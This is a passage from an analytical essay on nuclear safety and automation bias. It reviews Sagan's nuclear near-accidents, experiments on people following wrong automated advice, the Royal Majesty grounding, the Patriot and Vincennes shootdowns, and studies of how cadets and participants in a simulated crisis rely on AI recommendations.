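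Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using formerly classified archives. The forces were a hard case for Perrow's theory because they had strict discipline and many backups, and had never caused an accidental nuclear war. Sagan still found many more near-accidents than anyone had known about. He summarises several from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 in his half of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz. At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of ten test missiles, then launched the tenth in a previously scheduled test. Nobody in charge had considered how Soviet intelligence might interpret a launch from that base. At Malmstrom in Montana, officers rigged their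 missiles so they could launch them without outside authority.

Sagan also explained why organisations fail to learn from such events. Blaming junior operators is easier than changing a procedure, so leaders have reason to do it, and operators therefore have reason to hide mistakes. After the crisis, someone altered the evidence at Malmstrom before investigators could report what the officers had done. The military did not change the procedures behind these incidents, and commands repeated many of the same risky operations during the nuclear alert of October 1973.

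None of these events led to a detonation or a war, so one could argue that the safeguards worked. Sagan partly agrees. In the passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he concludes that the military did worse than people knew but better than they should have expected. We can't tell which theory is right from a few decades without a catastrophe, because both would predict that record if catastrophes are rare. Near-accidents are more informative, but each can be taken as evidence that one safeguard failed or that another held. Sagan's evidence about learning is stronger. High reliability theory requires organisations to learn from their mistakes, and altering the evidence prevented that, whatever happened afterwards.

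Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find high-reliability research of limited use for complex, high-risk systems, but they want to replace both high-reliability theory and normal accident theory with an approach that analyses the whole system.

### When safeguards cause accidents

Sagan's most striking example is a safeguard for the missile-warning radar that the United States built at Thule, Greenland, in the late 1950s. If the radar's signal stopped, commanders would not know whether a cable had failed or a Soviet attack had begun. NORAD therefore installed sensors at the base to report a nuclear explosion. SAC wanted its own confirmation, so it kept a B-52 bomber carrying thermonuclear weapons circling overhead to see whether the base was still there.

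Sagan found no sign that anyone at SAC headquarters or the Pentagon had considered what would happen if the bomber crashed and a weapon exploded. The radar would have gone silent, the sensors would have detected a nuclear explosion, and the bomber's crew would have stopped answering the radio. Three apparently separate sources would have falsely indicated an attack. One of the bombers crashed near the base in January 1968, but without a nuclear explosion. Even after the government cancelled the airborne alert that year, SAC kept planning for nuclear-armed flights over Thule in future crises.

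Thule illustrates a common-mode error, in which one cause defeats several safeguards together. Sagan later described two other ways backups can backfire. In social shirking, people take less care because they expect somebody else to catch the problem. In overcompensation, they take greater risks because they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a site that kept adding guards, and the results supported two of the three mechanisms. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replies that these arguments are a reason to think carefully about each added guard but do not show that adding guards has no substantial benefit. That seems right, and it applies equally to an AI system that checks a warning. The check may well help, but its designers need to ask what could make it fail at the same time as the system it checks.

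Perrow recommends abandoning the most dangerous systems, scaling them back, or making them simpler and more loosely coupled. Littlewood and Strigini likewise suggest arranging a system's surroundings so that nobody has to prove an extremely low failure rate. They cite guidelines for British nuclear power stations under which no one may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who need a lower failure rate must add separate protection. For a nuclear state, the closest equivalent is a second-strike capability, which lets its leaders wait for evidence from outside the warning system.

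## Why do people follow machines that are wrong?

Leaders who can wait for more evidence still have to notice when it contradicts the computer. People who work with automated aids often fail to notice. Psychologists distinguish omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, from commission errors, in which they follow the machine's wrong advice. Since the 1990s, experimenters have found high rates of both among students, airline pilots and doctors.

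### Students, pilots and a false fire warning

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that compared people monitoring a simulated cockpit with and without an automated aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the results should cause alarm about cockpit design. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the method and gives fuller figures.

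Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

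| Average result | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 88 routine events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | none given |
| Correct on all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the events that it failed to announce, while those without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. The aided students also followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, even though an infallible gauge or map on the same screen contradicted each one. They still did better overall, because the aid was usually right and helped them with routine events.

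The aid prevented about 11 routine mistakes and caused about six others, so its value depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If a mistake caused by the aid were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a routine one, the students would have been better off without it. That ratio reflects how often the experimenters made the aid fail, but an aid can improve the average score and still do more harm than good if the rare mistakes it causes are serious enough.

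The students underrated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. Their trust was too low by Lee and See's definition of calibration, but they still relied on the aid when they should not have. Correcting people's beliefs about a machine's overall reliability may therefore do little to stop them following its mistakes.

Professionals also follow automation that is wrong, though they may take the task more seriously than students in a laboratory do. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), used a simulator to test airline pilots who flew aircraft with computerised "glass" cockpits. The pilots missed about 55 per cent of the faults that the automation did not report. A message also falsely warned of an engine fire while the other engine instruments showed normal readings. Every pilot who received the warning eventually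 shut down the engine, even though pilots said in a questionnaire that such a message would not be enough by itself.

The pilots seem to have believed that there was a fire. They could have shut down the engine just as a precaution, since shutting down a healthy engine is usually survivable and ignoring a real fire may not be. But Mosier and colleagues found that when the pilots explained their decisions, they tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected in a fire but that had not been there.

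### Wrong advice in the clinic

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) reports an experiment in which medical students made the same errors when prescribing for simulated patients with software that checks prescriptions. When the software failed to flag a dangerous prescription, omission errors rose by between 25 and 33 per cent compared with no software, depending on the conditions. When it raised a false alert, the commission error rate was between 52 and 66 per cent. Correct alerts, however, greatly reduced prescribing errors.

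Real patients have also suffered from such errors. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article about LLMs in medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and patients were given unnecessary drugs in 10 per cent.

Experienced people are less likely to follow a machine's mistakes, but they still do so often. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced rated about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 per cent and 46 per cent.

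Doctors can follow wrong advice from an LLM even when they have been trained to check it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan received six written cases and advice from an LLM. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included checking its output. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors. The trial was small and used written cases, but it suggests that a general course in AI is not enough to make people catch its mistakes.

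### Less effort, or a better judge?

One explanation is that people follow machines to save mental effort. Mosier and colleagues describe automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). A pilot who reads a fire message no longer has to compare temperatures, pressures and warning lights. The shortcut usually works, so the pilot has little reason to give it up.

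If this is right, people should accept more bad advice when rejecting it takes more work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop*, where 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in an image-labelling task. Participants who had to correct any suggestion they marked as wrong accepted more wrong suggestions. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) also link automation bias to the mental load of a decision, and found the bias in single tasks where the answer was hard to check.

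However, Skitka's students who had the aid said they found the task as difficult as the others did and thought they had tried as hard. They were also no better at following the target with the joystick, as they might have been if the aid had freed much of their attention. People may save effort without noticing it, but these results suggest that laziness is not the whole explanation.

Another explanation is that people think the machine judges better than they do. Among Skitka's students, those who believed that following the aid made them more accurate also tended to follow more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match. They were partly right, since the aid did make them more accurate overall, but they were wrong to follow it when the screen showed better evidence.

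The radiologists had no infallible gauge to consult, so deferring to a good program could have been reasonable, as it can be for an officer who is less accurate than the warning software. But the program's answer can change how people see the other evidence. Someone who has read "suspicious" beside a scan may find a shadow they would otherwise have ignored, and then count it as independent evidence that the program is right.

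Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that it can seem natural to blame "complacency" for errors that have more complicated causes. They argue that how a person uses a computer's help depends on the particular case, the person's skill and the program's design. Suppose a program that highlights possible tumours leaves one scan unmarked. A doctor may reasonably treat the missing mark as weak evidence that the scan is clear and still miss a tumour. Urging the doctor to be more careful would not help much, because the doctor needs to know which tumours the program tends to miss.

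### Divided attention

In this research, complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. Researchers used to study it separately from automation bias, mostly by measuring how well people monitored machines rather than how they used advice. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. This can lead to automation bias, because someone who has not looked at the gauge has only the machine's message to rely on. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as novices.

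Consistent performance makes the problem worse. Lyell and Coiera review evidence that people make more of these errors when automation is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. The best-known demonstration is a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, whose participants flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system watched the engines. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed the same, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. Detection did not fall in the same way when participants had only the engines to watch. Varying reliability gives people repeated reasons to check a system, and they have very few reasons to check a missile-warning system that has been quiet for months.

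Some of the medical evidence does not fit this account. Interruptions and more complex tasks had no effect on automation bias in the prescribing experiment, and Lyell and Coiera found the bias among people who had only one task to do. Parasuraman and Manzey partly explain this by noting that people can look at something without taking it in. Someone who expects a gauge to agree with the computer may look straight at it and not notice that it disagrees. Dividing attention among too many tasks in too little time can therefore increase automation bias but is not necessary for it.

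### Sharing responsibility with the machine

The social shirking that Sagan described, which psychologists call social loafing, may also occur when the partner is a machine. In one study that Skitka cites, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. In Skitka's own experiment, students who agreed that the aid had let them "off-load" responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. But they answered that question after the flights, so some may have been rationalising their behaviour.

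If responsibility spreads so easily, adding another person may not fix the problem. Skitka tested this with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs on the same kind of simulation. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and pairs did no better than individuals. This shows that two people watching one screen are not automatically two independent checks. A second person with nothing else to do might still help, which the study did not test, because its co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, to imitate a real co-pilot's other duties.

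### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The *Royal Majesty*, Lee and See's example of too much trust, was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board when it ran aground near Nantucket Island on 10 June 1995. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives an unusually complete account of people trusting a machine over other evidence.

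The cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose 52 minutes after departure. The receiver lost the satellite signal and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading but does not allow for wind or current. It chirped for one second and displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed it to check for that mark. The autopilot followed the false positions for more than thirty hours while the wind and sea pushed the ship west. Lee and See give the time as 24 hours.

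The officers checked the ship's position every hour by plotting it by hand on a paper chart, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the chart always agreed with the electronic map. A separate radio system, Loran-C, had the correct position, but the officers regarded it as a backup in case the GPS failed, and they did not realise that the GPS had already failed.

As the ship approached land, there was more evidence that the map was wrong. The chief officer expected a buoy at the entrance to the shipping lanes, and a radar target appeared at about the right time and place. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it, but he accepted it as the right buoy because the map showed the ship on course. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), it was probably a different buoy, which marked a shoal about 17 miles west of the lanes.

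The second officer, who took over at 8 p.m., never saw the next buoy, but he told the captain that he had. He explained afterwards that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that the radar might not have picked up the buoy. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, and finally blue and white water straight ahead. He acknowledged each report but did not act on any of them. The ship ran aground at 10.25 p.m. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

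This case shows all the proposed causes. Plotting GPS coordinates took less effort than comparing two systems, and the officers thought the GPS was superior to the ship's other instruments, as it had been for three and a half years. The captain relied on his officers, who relied on the display. The NTSB concluded that the officers were "sailing the map display". It also blamed poor training, the short alarm and the design of the equipment. The accident illustrates automation bias well, but the NTSB's explanation does not independently confirm Mosier and Skitka's theory, because its analysis cites their research.

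### The ironies of automation

The better an automated system works, the harder it is for a person to step in when it fails. Bainbridge made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) about chemical plants, power stations and aircraft. Designers automate because they think operators are unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. These include watching the machine and taking over in an emergency, which require more skill than the routine work the machine now does.

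Operators lose their skill at manual control when they rarely use it. A skilled operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting, but someone who has only watched for months may overshoot and then struggle to tell whether the fault is in the plant or in their own corrections. People also find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use. Bainbridge noted a concern that the first automated plants relied on people who had learned by running them manually, and that the next generation would lack that experience.

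Even a skilled operator needs to know what has just happened. Bainbridge observed that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A person who suddenly takes over from a machine does not have that time and must act on very little information.

Monitoring is also hard for people. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without thinking about them. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* did much the same with their hourly plots. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need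 anyone to intervene, may require the most spending on operator training.

Later studies of pilots support part of this argument. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) describes research led by NASA psychologist Stephen Casner, in which pilots flew a simulator with less automation than usual. Their manual control held up fairly well, even when they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking needed to catch a machine's mistakes, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

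AI may be having a similar effect in medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of these patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The clinics did not assign doctors at random to use AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

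*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. In a test afterwards, the programmers who had used AI averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. This result concerns learning a new skill rather than losing an old one, and it matches Bainbridge's worry about the next generation.

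### When people reject good advice

People do not always defer to machines. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to predict outcomes such as how well business students would do, and let them choose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less willing to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They seem to have forgiven a person's errors more easily than a machine's.

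Aversion to algorithms is not universal either. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore gave people the same advice but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Members of the public gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. National security professionals who made forecasts in their work gave the algorithm's advice less weight than the public did, which made their answers less accurate.

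The findings are easier to reconcile given what people had seen the machine do. Dietvorst's participants saw the model's errors without having to look for them. The officers on the *Royal Majesty* would have discovered the error only by checking, and a long good record gave them little reason to. A crew could therefore rely too much on a warning system while it is quiet, then dismiss it after a few obvious false alarms. Experience and professional pride may matter too, since experts have more confidence in their own judgement.

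Sometimes people should leave the machine alone. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the Navy tells to keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers. The flight computer sets the angle better, and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. Kahn argues that simply putting a human in the loop gives a false sense of security. The carrier example supports this, but the Navy can test its computer on thousands of real launches.

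### Which remedies work?

Researchers have tried to reduce automation bias without causing algorithm aversion, with mostly modest effects. Making people accountable, by telling them they will have to justify their performance, has had mixed results. Telling pilots this made no significant difference in Mosier's experiment. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students made fewer errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance, but not when they were accountable only for other parts of the task, such as speed.

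Warning people about automation bias seems to work better than telling them to check. Skitka gave some of the 144 students the usual instructions, told others to verify every instruction from the aid, and taught the rest about omission and commission errors. Out of six wrong instructions, students with the usual training followed an average of 3.84, and those taught about the errors followed 2.59, about a third fewer. Neither the order to verify nor the word "Verify" beside each instruction on the screen had a significant effect. No type of training reduced omission errors, perhaps because it is easier to question a message that has appeared than to suspect that one is missing.

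A 2023 hiring experiment, *Check the box!*, measured how closely people examined the information behind an AI's assessments of job applicants. On one task, participants who had heard that the system made errors clicked on the detailed information 22 times on average, compared with 14.5 times for those made responsible for the decision and 12 times for a control group. These averages are a rough guide because individuals varied widely within each group, and more clicks do not guarantee better decisions.

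Showing operators actual failures during training may make the warning more convincing. When Bahner, Hüper and Manzey did this in a 2008 experiment, participants checked an automated aid more thoroughly, but some still followed a wrong diagnosis. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making the machine fail more often during real work, because operators would stop trusting it. Another way to keep people alert is to return control to them from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats this as a well-established way to prevent complacency, and it would also keep their skills in practice. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand briefly each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is too risky. Because a simulator cannot reproduce unknown faults, she recommended teaching general strategies rather than set responses.

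An AI's explanation can give an expert something to check, but it can also make a bad answer more persuasive. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that people were more likely to accept an AI's recommendations when it explained them, whether the recommendations were right or wrong.

People can instead decide before they see the machine's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other designs that make people stop and think, such as delaying the AI's answer. Together these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most. An organisation that lets users choose their own software may therefore lose the benefit, and in an emergency the extra step takes time.

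*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* concludes that remedies tested so far, including those that encourage checking, have had little success. Another approach is to have the equipment do more of the checking. The NTSB found that the *Royal Majesty* might not have run aground if the autopilot had compared GPS with Loran-C and sounded an alarm when they disagreed. It also recommended alarms that continue until someone turns them off. With such an alarm, the officers would not have had to suspect a fault before responding, although the crew would still have had to find out which system was wrong.

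## Do military operators rely too much on machines?

Military crews may have only seconds to work out which of two conflicting sources is wrong, and they may believe they are under attack. In 2003 American missile crews shot down allied aircraft that their software had misidentified as missiles. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, although the ship's combat system had accurate data about its flight. The official investigations make it harder to attribute the 2003 shootings to too much reliance on a machine and the *Vincennes* shooting to too little.

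### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, it misclassified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Patriot units shot down both aircraft, killing three crew members. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 Patriot engagements by American units in that campaign, so these two made up 18 per cent.

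Such mistakes were rare relative to the number of friendly flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights while Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles. The two mistakes amount to about one in 20,000 flights, but because there were so few real targets, they made up nearly a fifth of Patriot's engagements.

The board found that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft had worked very poorly, as it had in many exercises. A battery could also be "very much alone" because it received so little information from other radars. Patriot ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace full of friendly aircraft.

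Hawley, who examined the shootings for the Army Research Laboratory, attributes them partly to automation bias but traces the bias to decisions others had made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets, but the Army left this out of operator training. Patriot's culture emphasised "trusting the system without question", crews practised fixed drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which said that, after 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles, some of the skills officers needed to keep track of everything in the air had "atrophied". This is much like the loss of skill Bainbridge had predicted.

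The operators trusted the software too much, but the Army had taught them to do so and had not told them how it could fail.

### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Roughly seven minutes later the ship shot the airliner down, killing about 290 people. The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that uses radar and computers to track many targets at once. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the system's recordings with the crew's testimony.

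According to the recordings, the airliner climbed steadily at about 380 knots inside its assigned air corridor. Members of the crew believed it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them and gaining speed.

The mistake probably began with the equipment that reads aircraft identification codes. An operator left it pointed at the area around Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. The equipment seems to have picked up a military aircraft on the ground, whose code matched one that Iranian F-14s used. The operator announced an F-14. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the control room disputed the identification.

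A petty officer then began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although his screen would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested that this was "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed on the reports without checking his own display. The captain was occupied with the gunboats and had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

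The investigators concluded that Aegis had "functioned as designed", and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, go further and write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this output. The investigation does not support this. Adm. William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the investigation that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Aegis measured the aircraft's position, height and speed, and people decided what kind of aircraft it was.

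The *Vincennes* is therefore a poor example of algorithm aversion, because the crew had no advice from Aegis to reject. They trusted a reading from equipment that one of them had aimed at the wrong place, and they misread or did not check a display that was correct. The design made both errors easier, because the identification equipment did not automatically follow a moving target and the large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude.

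Even an accurate report of the altitude might not have saved the airliner. Gen. George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, because an unidentified aircraft was still heading for the ship and not answering its warnings. Crowe's view that Iran bore the main responsibility deserves some caution, because the military was investigating itself. But the recordings are strong evidence of what the aircraft did, and they contradicted the Navy's own crew.

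After the Patriot shootings, the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. That would not have helped the officers of the *Vincennes*, who already had full control but needed a quick way to check what their colleagues were telling them.

### An experiment with 9,000 adults

Accidents cannot show how common over-reliance is, because nobody investigates the cases in which a crew uses a machine well. Horowitz and Kahn therefore tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Participants had to decide from the shape of an aeroplane's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they saw ten partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds each. In most rounds they gave an answer, received a recommendation from an AI or a human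 analyst, and could then change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to overestimate it, and people who knew a lot to understand its limits. They combined each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into a score from 0 to 1. In their statistical model, the chance that someone changed an answer after advice from an AI was 20 per cent at the lowest score, rose to 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent at the highest. The actual rates peaked near the sample's average score of 0.23, so people with "a little" knowledge knew roughly as much as a typical adult.

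This curve is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it seems. It measures how often people changed their answers, and changing a wrong answer after good advice isn't bias. The experimenters also chose at random whether the advice was right, so the "extensively tested" AI was no more accurate than the one still in testing. The results therefore can't show whether people's trust matched the AI's reliability.

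The fall among the most knowledgeable participants is also uncertain. Only 25 people got full marks on both questions about AI. The model's coefficients give 16 per cent only for a perfect overall score, which nobody achieved. For the highest score anyone reached, 0.86, they give about 19 per cent, almost the same as at the bottom of the scale.

The evidence that knowledge helps is better for participants who had done badly during practice. As their AI background increased, the share of their changes that corrected a mistake, rather than introducing one, rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent.

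### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| Result | Cadets | Civilians |
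|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice (share of all easier rounds with AI advice) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (estimated share of rounds in which it was wrong) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected right AI advice (share of all easier rounds with AI advice) | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

The headline rates of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent understate how often participants followed wrong advice, because they seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues analysed only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, both rates roughly doubled. The cadets were still less than half as likely as the civilians to follow wrong advice.

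The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to interpret because they seem to include people who had already answered correctly. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, but they counted everyone who received right advice and did not change their answer. If the AI was right in about half the rounds, this method counts the cadets as rejecting its advice in nearly nine-tenths of those. People who identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly are unlikely to have disagreed with right advice that often, and most of them had probably agreed with it from the start.

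The study does show that these cadets followed wrong advice less often than these civilians. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may be the reason, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. But the cadets were also much better at the task. The civilians scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than chance with only two possible answers. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to take advice and little chance of noticing when it is wrong. In the original survey, participants with perfect practice scores changed their answers 18 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got every practice round wrong. The gap between cadets and civilians remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

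The three years between the surveys are another problem, because ChatGPT and similar tools became popular in that time. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising aeroplanes does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. But they also say the new tools explain some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI. Surveying a new group of civilians in 2025 would have made the comparison more convincing. The cadets were also volunteers from one country and mostly men, whereas the civilians came from nine countries and were mostly women.

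One result does suggest the cadets used better judgement. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians changed theirs almost equally often for both. In Lee and See's terms, the cadets' trust had better resolution, at least in response to the experimenters' descriptions of the adviser.

The experiment could not measure omission errors. Participants could change an answer only after seeing a recommendation, so nobody had the chance to catch something the AI had failed to mention. The results therefore do not show how cadets would respond if a warning system missed an attack. The cadets also knew that a wrong answer would not kill anyone.

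### Serving personnel and officers

A larger experiment found strong evidence that serving personnel were too reluctant to follow AI ("algorithm aversion"), especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes the study's abstract. The participants, 2,015 Israeli military personnel, used a replica of a real AI system that supports targeting decisions. Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

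The replica makes this study more realistic than the aeroplane task. However, someone who refuses to approve a strike that would kill many civilians may object to the strike rather than the algorithm. Explanations can also make bad advice more persuasive, as they did in Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

Paul Lushenko, of the US Army War College, has studied officers' trust in machines by asking them about imaginary systems. The experiment varied nine attributes of the technology, including its use and oversight, to see which affected trust (Modern War Institute, *Trust but verify*). Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports that service members doubted the merits of teaming up with machines in a war against a power nearly as strong as the United States. Their trust depended on a system's technical specifications, how effective they thought it was, and how it was regulated.

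In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers training for senior posts at the Army and Naval War Colleges about AI that would support strategic decisions. Their trust again depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. Officers could also support adopting a system without trusting it.

The officers in these surveys were more senior than the participants in the West Point study, but they gave opinions on a described system rather than responding to advice from one. Skitka's students relied on a cockpit aid even though they underrated it. Sceptical officers could likewise rely on an AI, especially if their commanders had adopted it and expected them to use it.

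### A simulated nuclear crisis

The experiment closest to a nuclear decision comes from an undergraduate thesis, Tao's *AI-nuclear integration*. It put 113 people in a position like that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computer's warning of an American attack was false. Each participant faced five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea. They had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

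Some participants had only the indicators. Others also saw a risk assessment that Tao had written but presented as the work of an AI. For one group this assessment was roughly right in all of the first four crises, while for another it greatly exaggerated the danger in one of them. In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the supposed AI assessment put the chance of an attack at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

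Of the people whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of those without an AI and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen it fail. These percentages fit groups of 35, 34 and 44 people, which would mean 11, 3 and 4 launches. The AI used the same indicators that the participants could see, so the only reason to prefer its judgement was that it might interpret them better, and four good results were weak evidence of that.

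Seeing one failure seems to have removed the effect, which agrees with the training experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey. But the fifth crisis tested only how people respond to bad advice. If the AI had correctly detected an attack that was not obvious from the indicators, people who had seen it fail might have wrongly ignored its warning.

Tao acknowledges the study's limits. About two-thirds of the participants had no relevant expertise, and the study tested the effect in only one crisis. No group received the same advice from a human expert, so the participants might have deferred to any confident adviser. About one in eleven people launched without any AI telling them to, even though the indicators were mild, which suggests that some did not treat the choice as they would a real one. Participants were also deciding whether to start a nuclear war, whereas an officer in Petrov's position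 has to judge whether one has already begun.

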